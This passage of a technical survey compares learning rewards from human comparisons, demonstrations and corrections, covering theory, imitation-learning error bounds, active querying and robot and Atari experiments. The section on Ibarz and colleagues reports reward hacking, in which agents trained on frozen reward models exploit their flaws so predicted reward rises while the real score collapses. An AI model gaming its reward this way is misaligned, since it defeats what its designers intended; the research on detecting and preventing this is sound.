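*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations. A demonstration implies that the expert's trajectory is at least as good as every other from the same starting state. Comparisons can establish each of these facts separately, so they can provide all the information that demonstrations do. They can also rank two mediocre trajectories, whose order demonstrations may not reveal.

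The main condition is that people can compare any two trajectories, including ones that start in different places and ones that no sensible policy would produce. Their answers must also be free of error, and the demonstrations must leave at least one ranking undetermined. The proof treats a demonstration as a ranking of trajectories, which makes sense when an action taken in a given situation always has the same result. When results depend on chance, as on the risky delivery route, an expert's choice can give information about average results that rankings of finished trips do not.

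When a learner asks only a few questions, demonstrations narrow down the reward the most. Larian and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid whose reward had two unknown weights. They drew between 1 and 20 random questions of each type, repeated this 100 times, and measured what share of the possible weights still fitted the answers. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every number of questions. A single demonstration ruled out most of the possible weights, while comparisons needed about 15 questions to come close.

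The test counted questions, not minutes, so it does not show that demonstrations take less time. It also used perfect demonstrators. The drivers in Basu and colleagues' study preferred a car that drove more cautiously than they did, so their demonstrations would have quickly led such a learner to the wrong reward.

More feedback of either type also cannot make up for a narrow environment. Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment can reveal differences between rewards that the first cannot, some wrong rewards will fit all possible feedback from the first. If a robot has only worked in kitchens without rugs, more questions about those kitchens cannot teach it whether to avoid rugs.

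### When no set of scores fits people's choices

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each option has one score, but a group's choices may not fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of doctors rank three drafts in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce the group's preferences, even though each doctor is consistent.

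*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to people's real choices, as measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs in the data. Pairs that appear more often count for more.

The learned scores can therefore depend on which pairs the team collected. If all three pairs of drafts appear equally often, the drafts get equal scores. If the team never asks doctors to compare A and C, the model fits the remaining data perfectly and predicts that 80 per cent of doctors prefer A to C, when only a third do.

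More data does not remove the error caused by a preference model that doesn't fit. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000. The average error in the predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model held, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when it did not. Part of the remaining 6.6 points was due to the model itself.

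They also advise suspicion of pairs in which someone produced the winning answer by editing the losing one. The Bradley-Terry model is appropriate if the two answers to a prompt come from independent sources, and these pairs badly violate that condition. This affects a common way of using corrections, in which the learner treats the doctor's edited draft as the winner over the original. Such pairs may still be useful, but their scores deserve less trust.

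Even when the model holds, how quickly the learner gets the order right depends on the *margin*, which is the difference in score between the two options, and on *connectivity*, which measures how well the collected comparisons cover the differences that will matter later. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. SHP had smaller margins than HH-RLHF (8.8 against 10.8) but over four times the connectivity, and the model trained on it was more accurate (78 per cent against 74). The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data was the most accurate, at 82 per cent. That data had less connectivity than SHP but the largest margins.

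### Choosing questions that tell more

A badly chosen comparison carries far less than one bit. In *active selection*, the learner picks each question for the information it expects from the answer. The usual measure is *information gain*, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward. An equivalent form is easier to compute:

$$I(c; r) = H(c) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(c \mid r)\big].$$

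The entropy H(c) measures, in bits, the learner's uncertainty about which option the person will choose. The learner subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the reward were known, because that part comes from the person's indecision. The best question is one that the person can answer confidently but the learner cannot predict.

Suppose a robot arm does not know whether its user cares mainly about speed or mainly about keeping away from a laptop, and considers both equally likely. It could ask about three pairs of paths:

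| Path A and path B | Chance of choosing A if speed matters | Chance of choosing A if the laptop matters | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and near the laptop, slow and far from it | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| Two nearly identical paths | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Fast and far from the laptop, slow and near it | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

A learner that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were would rate the nearly identical paths as highly as the useful pair. An older method, *volume removal*, has a similar weakness. It picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards, and it can ask people to compare a path with itself.

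In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), people answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, and found the information-gain questions significantly easier. A user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared questions chosen by information gain with random ones. The robot's behaviour was 1.95 times as likely to get the better rating when it had learned from the information-gain questions, although the evidence for a difference was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

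Even with active selection, a comparison gives the learner at most one bit of information. The gains from active selection also tend to shrink as the learner becomes more certain. Each question depends on all the earlier answers, so people have to answer one at a time and wait while the system computes the next one. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) addresses this by choosing several questions at once.

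For language models, researchers disagree about which pairs to choose:

- *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, because their outcome is the most uncertain, and gives a guarantee on the number of labels its method needs.
- Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. They matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels.
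- *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit over random selection when a model trains by DPO on fresh samples of its own answers. The experiments covered one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Part of the disagreement may come from different goals. A near-tie helps locate the exact boundary between better and worse if the judge can answer reliably. A clear difference is easier to judge and may give a stronger training signal, even if the learner could have predicted the winner. When a model already produces varied and mostly sensible answers, random pairs may be good enough. The large savings in labels are therefore real in some settings, but a team cannot assume them.

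A learner can also use information gain to choose between a demonstration and a comparison as its next query. Jeon and colleagues tried this in simulated grids with three unknown reward weights and error-free answers. Demonstrations worked better early on, when the learner had little information, but their benefit soon levelled off. Comparisons narrowed down the reward more slowly but eventually more precisely. Choosing between the two at each step combined speed with precision. The experiment assumed that every query took the same effort, but Jeon and colleagues note that the calculation can easily account for people's time.

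## What has been proved about learning from comparisons and from expert actions

An algorithm's *query complexity* is the number of questions it must ask the expert to reach a given performance. Researchers have proved bounds on it for both kinds of feedback, but under such different assumptions that the bounds can't be compared directly. The proofs are more useful for showing what each method depends on. Learning from expert actions depends mostly on how errors build up over a long task, while learning from comparisons depends mostly on the number of actions and how close the best two are. However, learning from comparisons can produce a policy better than the expert's own.

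### How copying errors build up

Suppose a cloned driving policy makes 1,000 decisions per trip. In states like those in the demonstrations, it chooses wrongly once in 10,000 decisions, so about one trip in ten contains an error. An error can take the car somewhere that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case every later decision is bad too. Errors come halfway through a trip on average, so each then spoils about 500 steps, and the average trip has nearly 50 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each error spoiled only one step. Doubling the length of the trip roughly quadruples the worst-case figure, because a trip is about twice as likely to contain an error and each error spoils about twice as many steps.

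This is *compounding error*. Let H be the number of steps, J(π) the expected total cost of a policy when each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε the error rate in the states the expert visits. The bound that Ross and colleagues give for cloning is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + H^2\varepsilon,$$

and on some problems the loss really does grow with the square of H.

DAgger collects the expert's labels in states that the learner itself reaches. If ε is now the error rate in those states, the guarantee becomes, apart from a constant,

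$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uH\varepsilon.$$

Here u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could always get the car back on course after five bad steps, u would be 5, and the loss in the example would fall from about 50 steps to about 0.5. But if a wrong action can send the car off a cliff, even the expert can't recover, so u can be as large as H, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

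The error rate may be higher under DAgger, because one policy has to copy the expert both in ordinary states and in the unusual states that its earlier versions reached by mistake. If the error rate rose tenfold, the loss in the example would be 5 steps, still far below 50.

### Learning what each error costs

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out an absurd consequence. Once a car has left the cliff, the expert just steers straight ahead, which is very easy to copy. A learner that cares only about agreement may therefore learn to drive off the cliff. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, learns from costs instead:

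1. The current policy performs the task up to a randomly chosen moment.
2. The system tries some action in the state it has reached.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the task.
4. The system records the total cost from step 2 onwards, and trains the next policy to choose actions for which this cost is low.

With enough data, the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most H times the average difference between the cost of the action it chooses and that of the lowest-cost action available. This guarantee is stronger than DAgger's because it compares the learner's choices with the lowest-cost action rather than with what the expert usually does, so the learner can outperform the expert. But the expert has to finish the task every time the system tries one action, and someone has to be able to measure the cost.

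AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is too good. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert drives the short road safely, so the recorded costs are lower for that road. If no policy available to the learner can steer that precisely, the learner will choose the short road and eventually fall off, although it could have driven the long road safely.

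### When cloning does better than expected

The H² bound was long a standard argument for asking experts for labels during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning with the usual logarithmic loss does better than the bound suggests. Suppose the learner has n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and total reward lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

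$$\text{shortfall in total reward} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 demonstrations and a million candidate policies, the shortfall is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 14 per cent of R, however many steps the task has. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals H, so this limit grows in proportion to H rather than to its square.

The proof bounds the share of trajectories in which the learner departs from the expert at any point. The logarithmic loss, summed over a demonstration, measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising it makes the share of trajectories with a departure fall in proportion to 1/n. The learner and the expert are in the same states until the first departure, so this share is the same whichever of them is acting. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most R, which gives the bound. The older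 H²ε formula remains correct, but its worst case requires errors scattered over many trajectories, and the logarithmic loss limits how many trajectories contain any error.

The number of demonstrations cloning needs still depends on the policy and the expert. The table covers the case where each step can earn up to one point and the learner is allowed to lose a fixed number of points in total.

| Policy and expert | Demonstrations needed grow with | Can labels on the learner's own states do better in general? |
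|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps, predictable expert | H | No |
| A separate policy for each step, predictable expert | H² | Yes, they grow with uH |
| One policy for all steps, expert who varies | H² at worst | No |

Nearly all practical systems use one network for every step, so the first and third rows matter most. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall of cloned policies did not increase with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues still think DAgger's practical benefits are probably real, and that the theory is too coarse to explain them. In practice, for example, the candidate policies may not include the expert's.

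Counting labels instead of whole trajectories reveals one benefit of interactive labelling. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a version of DAgger in which the expert labels a single state from each run. If one label costs C times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration, their guarantee is better than cloning's when C is well below R/u, where R is the most a run can earn and u is the most a wrong action can lose. For example, if a run can earn up to 100 points and a wrong action loses at most 5, the guarantee is better when each label costs much less than 20 steps of demonstration.

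Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots. With half as many labelled states, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks, though it gained less on the easier ones. The experts were trained networks, so the experiment did not measure C for people. It may be high, because a person has to understand an unfamiliar situation before labelling it. For example, a doctor would probably rather write a sentence of her own than read half of a model's draft to supply the next word.

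#### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument applies only if the learner usually chooses exactly the expert's action. A language model can choose the same word as the expert, but a robot will almost never match the expert's steering angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 10 per cent per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

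This can happen even if the machine settles on its own after a disturbance and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. In the proof, the learner faces one of two machines, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the data which one it is. Each expert's corrections steady its own machine but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both machines but would not copy the expert. Any smooth, predictable policy that does copy the expert makes one of the machines unstable.

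More complex policies can avoid this exponential growth in error, for example by choosing several actions at a time (*action chunking*). Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can also prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. But if the machine is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth. Compounding error is therefore a more serious problem for robots than for language models.

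#### Several acceptable answers

A doctor could give the dizzy patient many acceptable replies, and there may be no simple rule that predicts which one the doctor will write. It is then hard to defend the assumption that the learner's candidate policies include the expert's. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) assumes instead that the rule for which answers are correct comes from a limited set. Under this weaker assumption, training that maximises the probability of the demonstrated answers can fail. A different algorithm succeeds, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

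Demonstrators also make mistakes. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, ask how much it helps if the learner may return several answers and is scored on the best one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, only one is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52 per cent of the time. A learner that returns one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the more common answer with 95 per cent confidence. If the demonstrator is right 51 per cent of the time, it needs about 6,800. A learner that returns both answers needs no demonstrations, because one of them is always right.

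In general, if ε is now the permitted shortfall relative to the demonstrator, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows with 1/ε² when the learner gives one answer but only with 1/ε when it gives two or more. The result assumes a known, finite set of possible reward functions. It also assumes that something picks out the best answer afterwards, and Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much an imperfect selector would lose. If a person picks the answer, the effort of comparing offsets part of the saving in demonstrations.

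### Comparing only when the best action is in doubt

Sekhari and colleagues designed two algorithms that learn from comparisons while requesting as few as possible. The first, AURORA, is for tasks in which an action does not affect the next situation. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a situation x, such as a new component to pick up, and has A possible actions.

A *preference function* f(x, a, b) gives the strength of the expert's preference for action a over action b in situation x, and is negative if the expert prefers b. The expert's real function is f\*, and a stronger preference makes the expert more likely to choose the better action. The learner starts with a set F of possible functions that includes f\*, and each round runs as follows:

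1. The learner keeps every function that is still consistent with the data.
2. It finds the action that each remaining function ranks first.
3. If they all rank the same action first, the learner takes it without asking.
4. Otherwise, the learner draws two actions from those ranked first and asks the expert to compare them.
5. The answer updates the learner's current prediction of the expert's preferences.

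Expert answers are noisy, so a single surprising answer should not eliminate a function. The learner therefore compares each function with the predictions it made at the time of its earlier questions, and keeps those that stay close overall. Let qᵢ be the i-th question, made up of a situation and two actions, and pᵢ the strength of preference that the learner predicted for it. A function f stays in the set as long as

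$$\sum_{i} \big(p_i - f(q_i)\big)^2 \le \beta.$$

The threshold β is large enough that the expert's real function almost certainly stays in the set.

Suppose a robot can grip a processor from the side, from above or by a corner. If some of the remaining functions rank the side grip first and others rank the grip from above first, the robot may ask about those two. It doesn't ask about the corner grip, because no remaining function ranks it first. Each answer also affects predictions for similar components, so the robot doesn't have to start again with every new processor.

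In step 4, the learner at first draws its two actions at random. It also keeps a running estimate of how much reward it may have lost. Once the estimate passes a limit, the learner starts to favour actions that currently look good.

### How many comparisons it needs

AURORA's guarantees depend on two properties of the task. The *gap* Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other, in any situation. The *eluder dimension* d measures how long a sequence of questions can be when the earlier answers never determine the next one. It is small when preferences follow a simple pattern, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

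*Regret* is the total reward lost by not always taking the best action. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$\text{Regret} \lesssim \min\Big\{\sqrt{AT\beta},\; \frac{A^2\beta^2 d}{\Delta}\Big\}, \qquad \text{Queries} \lesssim \min\Big\{T,\; \frac{A^3\beta^3 d^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

The first regret bound holds for any task, and implies that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The second hardly grows with T, because a learner on a favourable task eventually stops making mistakes and stops asking for feedback. Whenever two remaining functions give different best actions, they must differ by at least Δ on some pair, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen.

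Halving the gap quadruples the query bound because the expert's answers are noisier when the gap is smaller. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an expert picks the better of two actions 52.5 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.1, and just over 51 per cent of the time at a gap of 0.05. If a few situations have almost no gap, the algorithm still works, but it may keep querying the expert in those situations.

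Doubling the number of actions multiplies the query bound by eight. With 10 actions, a gap of 0.1, an eluder dimension of 5 and β set to 1, the bound is 2.5 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Until T exceeds that figure, the learner could ask for a comparison in every round and stay within the bound.

The number of questions actually needed may be much lower. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret must ask on the order of A/Δ² questions on some task, which is 1,000 in this example. Such an algorithm therefore cannot improve the dependence on the gap Δ, but it might improve the dependence on the number of actions A. They suspect that comparisons are at some disadvantage here, because A actions form about A² pairs.

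Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, removed the number of actions, A, from the bound for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. With d features, their algorithm needs about d²/Δ² comparisons, an improvement by a factor of A³. Testing one action also gives information about actions with similar features, so the learner does not have to test each separately. But the algorithm has to know the gap Δ in advance or try several values, while AURORA does not have to do either.

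### How a learner can surpass the expert

Sekhari and colleagues' second algorithm, AURORAE, handles tasks with many steps by running a separate copy of AURORA for each of the H steps. At each step the learner may ask the expert to compare two actions, and then takes one of the two at random. The expert compares them by reward-to-go under their own usual policy, πₑ. The query bound and the main part of the regret bound are each H times AURORA's. Regret now means the expert's total reward minus the learner's, so it is negative when the learner earns more than the expert.

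Suppose a delivery driver always leaves the depot by the main road, which scores 6 points, but recognises that taking a side street and then driving as usual would score 8. A policy cloned from the driver's actions takes the main road and scores 6. DAgger also scores 6, because the driver is asked only for the action they would take, which is still the main road. A learner trained on the driver's judgement of which road is better takes the side street and scores 8.

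The proof splits the difference between the expert and the learner into two parts:

$$V^{\pi_e} - V^{\pi} = \sum_{h}\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q^{\pi_e}(x_h,a) - Q^{\pi_e}(x_h,a_h)\big] - \sum_{h}\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q^{\pi_e}(x_h,a) - V^{\pi_e}(x_h)\big].$$

V is the expected total reward from a state onwards, and the averages are over states the learner reaches. The first sum is what the learner loses by not taking the action the expert rates highest, and it becomes small on average as the learner gathers comparisons. The second sum is the *advantage term*, which is how much the expert loses by acting out of habit instead of taking the action they rate highest. For the driver, the first sum falls to 8 − 8 = 0 and the second is 8 − 6 = 2, so the learner ends up 2 points ahead of the expert.

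If the driver already took the side street, the advantage term would be 8 − 8 = 0, and the learner would only match the driver. The same is true of any expert who always acts on their own best judgement, so the gain requires an expert who judges better than they act. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, the conference version of the paper, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues describe the most favourable case, where the expert could improve by at least a fixed amount at every step in every state. If that amount is 0.2 and the task has 10 steps, the learner eventually averages at least 2 points more than the expert.

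Such people probably exist. For example, an operator may know exactly how a robot arm should move but be unable to produce the motion with a joystick. The drivers in Basu and colleagues' study preferred a more cautious driving style than their own, although they judged whole rides rather than single actions.

The proof does not show that only comparisons can produce this gain. It assumes that an expert's action reflects what they usually do, but the driver could answer "the side street" if asked for the best road instead of the usual one. AggreVaTe can also surpass the expert, though it needs to observe rewards. Comparisons have a clearer advantage when an expert would not think of the better action without seeing it.

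The improvement also extends only one decision beyond the expert's usual behavior. Suppose a ring road is worth 10 points if the driver then takes a tunnel, but only 5 to this driver, who never takes the tunnel. The driver will rate the ring road below both other routes, so the learner will not discover that it could be the best.

### What the guarantee requires

AURORAE's bounds apply only when the number of actions is finite, so they do not cover continuous actions such as a steering angle or joint force. A language model has a finite number of actions, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, A³ is 125 trillion. A designer could limit the learner to a short list of candidate actions in each state, but the learner could then do no better than the best action on the list.

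The expert's preferences must also be consistent. If the expert prefers A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. A group can break this rule even if each member follows it, as with the doctors who ranked three drafts. The learner's starting set of functions must include the expert's real one, and the learner must have a correct model of how the strength of a preference affects the chance of each answer.

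The most demanding assumption is probably foresight, because the expert has to judge each action as if they would take over afterwards. People judging a robot may instead imagine the robot or an ideal operator continuing, and either would change the answer. Even a perfect answer can mislead a learner that cannot match the expert's later actions, as on the road between the cliffs. An unskilled operator can cause the opposite problem by rejecting a good grip because they would fumble the next step, even if the robot would not.

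Sekhari and colleagues report no experiments and leave practical versions of their algorithms to future work. Ji and colleagues built a practical version of theirs for language models. It collects a human preference only when the model is uncertain about a pair of answers, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. This version used about half as many human labels as ordinary DPO and performed slightly better, but the proof does not cover it.

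## Training experiments with robots and simulated agents

Training experiments measure how well a system performs after people have taught it. Most use computer games or simulated robots, because these have a built-in score. Researchers hide the score from the learner during training and use it afterwards to measure performance. They can also build a simulated teacher that uses the score to answer questions, for example by always choosing the higher-scoring of two clips.

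### Learning from comparisons alone

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on comparisons without any demonstrations. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and compared clips, taking an average of three to five seconds per pair. Each experiment with human teachers took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, and they judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

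Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated comparisons never matched those trained on the true score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Human feedback worked better in the racing game Enduro, where an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes a car and so learns little from the score. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent outperformed one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

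The researchers also used comparisons to teach behaviours for which no score existed. The one-legged robot learned its backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly which behaviours they wanted.

The agents needed human comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only from early play and was inaccurate for later play.

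Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari experiment cost about \$25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. The labor estimate applies to short clips that untrained people can judge. The experiment did not include agents trained on demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether comparisons cost less than demonstrations.

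### Adding demonstrations in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the two types of feedback separately and together. Their combined method works as follows:

1. An expert game tester plays the game, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded moves.
2. A teacher compares clips of the policy's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the answers train a reward model.
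3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model, while still learning to rate the expert's moves above others.
4. The teacher compares clips of the latest play, the reward model learns from the new answers, and the process returns to step 3.

They used nine games and up to 6,800 comparisons per game, mostly from a simulated teacher. The benefit of adding demonstrations to comparisons varied widely:

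| Game | Effect of adding demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Essential, with no progress from comparisons alone |
| Hero, Q\*bert | Large benefit |
| Beamrider, Breakout, Pong | No significant effect |
| Seaquest | Possibly harmful |
| Enduro | Harmful |

Demonstrations helped most where an agent is unlikely to find good behaviour by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before earning any points. An untrained agent almost never does this, so its clips all look equally useless and comparing them gives it very little information. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, brought a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set.

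Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They measured this time by the number of comparisons, which leaves out the time the expert spent playing. This probably matters little, because playing took much less time than comparing. The Beamrider demonstrations, for example, contain about 45 minutes of play, while 3,400 comparisons at four seconds each take nearly four hours.

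With only about 1,000 comparisons, the method that combined them with demonstrations also beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro it surpassed human play, which even perfect imitation could only have matched.

#### Helpful teachers and loopholes

When contractors replaced the simulated teacher, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. This was partly because the contractors tried to help the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and it then got stuck repeating that behaviour. They also penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, although deaths don't lower the game's score.

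Ibarz and colleagues also stopped updating reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. It persisted only when the reward model was no longer updated. When comparisons continued, a teacher could mark the new behaviour as bad soon after it appeared.

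### Learning from ranked poor demonstrations

An agent can also outperform its teacher when all the demonstrations are poor, if someone ranks them. T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), turns a ranking into comparisons between pieces of the demonstrations. A reward model learns to give higher scores to pieces from higher-ranked demonstrations, and a policy then trains on that reward.

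T-REX trains a reward model on ranked demonstrations. Suppose a robot runs at one, two and three metres per second in three demonstrations, and a person ranks the fastest first. A policy that copied the best demonstration would run at three metres per second. A reward model may instead learn that faster is better, and a policy trained with it can then reach five. In tests on simulated robots, T-REX policies performed significantly better than the demonstrations they had learned from, at every level of demonstration quality for two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. T-REX needs only a record of the states in each demonstration, not the demonstrator's actions.

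The ranking is preference-based feedback, so T-REX uses both types. It also relies on the trend continuing beyond the data. If the robot happened to lean further forward in the faster runs, the reward model might learn to reward leaning, and a robot trained on that reward could fall over.

### Six types of feedback under equal conditions

Metz and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, with six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six environments involved walking or swimming robots, three involved driving, and in one a robot arm swept an object into a hole. The researchers first trained expert agents on the true reward and then used the experts and the reward to simulate a teacher:

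| Type of feedback | What the simulated teacher provided |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the reward a segment earned |
| Comparison | The better of two segments, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A segment of expert behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's attempt from the same starting point, if it beat the original |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar states and actions |
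| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

Each dataset had 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for descriptions. The segments came from agents at 20 stages of training, so they included clumsy and skilled behaviour. For each type of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent on it. They repeated this with five datasets.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, but demonstrations worked best in Swimmer, where the robot moves through a fluid. In each environment, at least one other type of feedback matched or beat comparisons. In three environments, some types produced agents as good as the experts, while in others, such as Swimmer and Ant, every type produced agents that were much worse than those trained on the true reward. Metz and colleagues see the results as challenging the assumption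 that comparisons are better than other types of feedback.

A reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its agent's performance. Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections agreed less with the true reward than the others did. Yet in Humanoid, which simulates a walking human figure, demonstrations led to nearly expert behaviour. In Ant, agreement was high but the agents were still mediocre. A reward model can be wrong about many situations without harm if it still leads the agent towards good behaviour.

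#### Adding noise

Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. For ratings, comparisons and descriptions, they added noise to the underlying rewards, so a comparison was more likely to flip if the two segments had similar rewards. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions.

As noise increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most agreement with the true reward. Those trained on descriptions were more stable, and those trained on demonstrations changed less but had started with lower agreement. The final agents often still performed well even when their reward models were much less accurate. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that noise makes the reward model learn mainly from clear differences, because noise mostly scrambles pairs that were nearly equal.

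Comparisons did relatively well when there was little feedback, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably worse. This favours comparisons for small projects, although Metz and colleagues warn that how they reduced the datasets may have disadvantaged ratings and descriptions.

The researchers also tried averaging the reward models from all six types of feedback. The combination matched the best single type in HalfCheetah but was no better than average in Walker2d. In an earlier, simpler experiment, adding corrections, which had performed worst, made the combinations worse.

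#### What a simulated teacher leaves out

Experiments with a simulated teacher don't measure human effort. Metz and colleagues used the same number of segments for every feedback type, but the work needed to give 10,000 answers varies greatly by type. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 11 hours. Nobody could correct Humanoid 10,000 times by setting the force at each joint. Descriptions would be harder still, because a person would have to assign a number to an average of many joint angles and speeds. The type that performed best in simulation may therefore be the hardest for people to give.

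The simulated errors are also simpler than human ones. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may understate mistakes such as pressing the wrong button. The noise also doesn't imitate a driver's habits or a labeller's preference for confident answers. The experiment is good evidence of how much a learner can gain from each type of feedback when the answers are available, but it doesn't show which type a team should pay for.

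### Corrections as sets of acceptable actions

A learner can also get more from a correction by changing how it interprets the answer. Behavioural cloning treats a corrected action as exactly right, while preference-based training uses only the fact that it was better than the robot's own. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, propose a middle course, in which a correction marks out a set of acceptable actions. In the simplest version, the set contains every action closer to the person's action a_h than to the robot's action a_r:

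$$\hat{A}(a_r, a_h) = \{\,a : \lVert a - a_h \rVert \le \lVert a - a_r \rVert\,\}.$$

Suppose a robot moves its hand at 10 centimetres per second and a person signals that it should go slower. The person has given only a direction, so the software assumes a small change, to 8. Cloning would train the robot to move at exactly 8, even if the best speed is 4. The set of acceptable speeds contains every speed up to 9, including 4. The difference matters more as the robot improves. Once it has slowed to 5, a target of 8 would speed it up again, but 5 is already in the set.

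Training raises the probability that the policy chooses an action in the set. A single set still includes many bad actions, such as not moving, which later corrections have to exclude. The method can also narrow each set by adding more boundaries around the direction of the correction.

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. They compared it with diffusion policy, a strong cloning method that generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. The table gives average success rates.

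| Corrections | Sets of actions | Exact targets (diffusion policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 96% |
| With random errors | 91% | 34% |
| Direction only | 93% | 2% |

With accurate corrections, the sets had no advantage. A third method, which learned only that the person's action was better than the robot's, succeeded 44 per cent of the time on one task and never on the other three, even with accurate corrections. The researchers argue that knowing which action was better can be enough to train a simpler policy that keeps its actions close to a single average, so the result does not show that comparisons are ineffective in general.

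The shape of the set has to suit the feedback. A circle around the person's action gave the highest success rate, 97 per cent, when corrections were accurate, but it failed completely when the person gave only a direction, because the circle then left out the best action.

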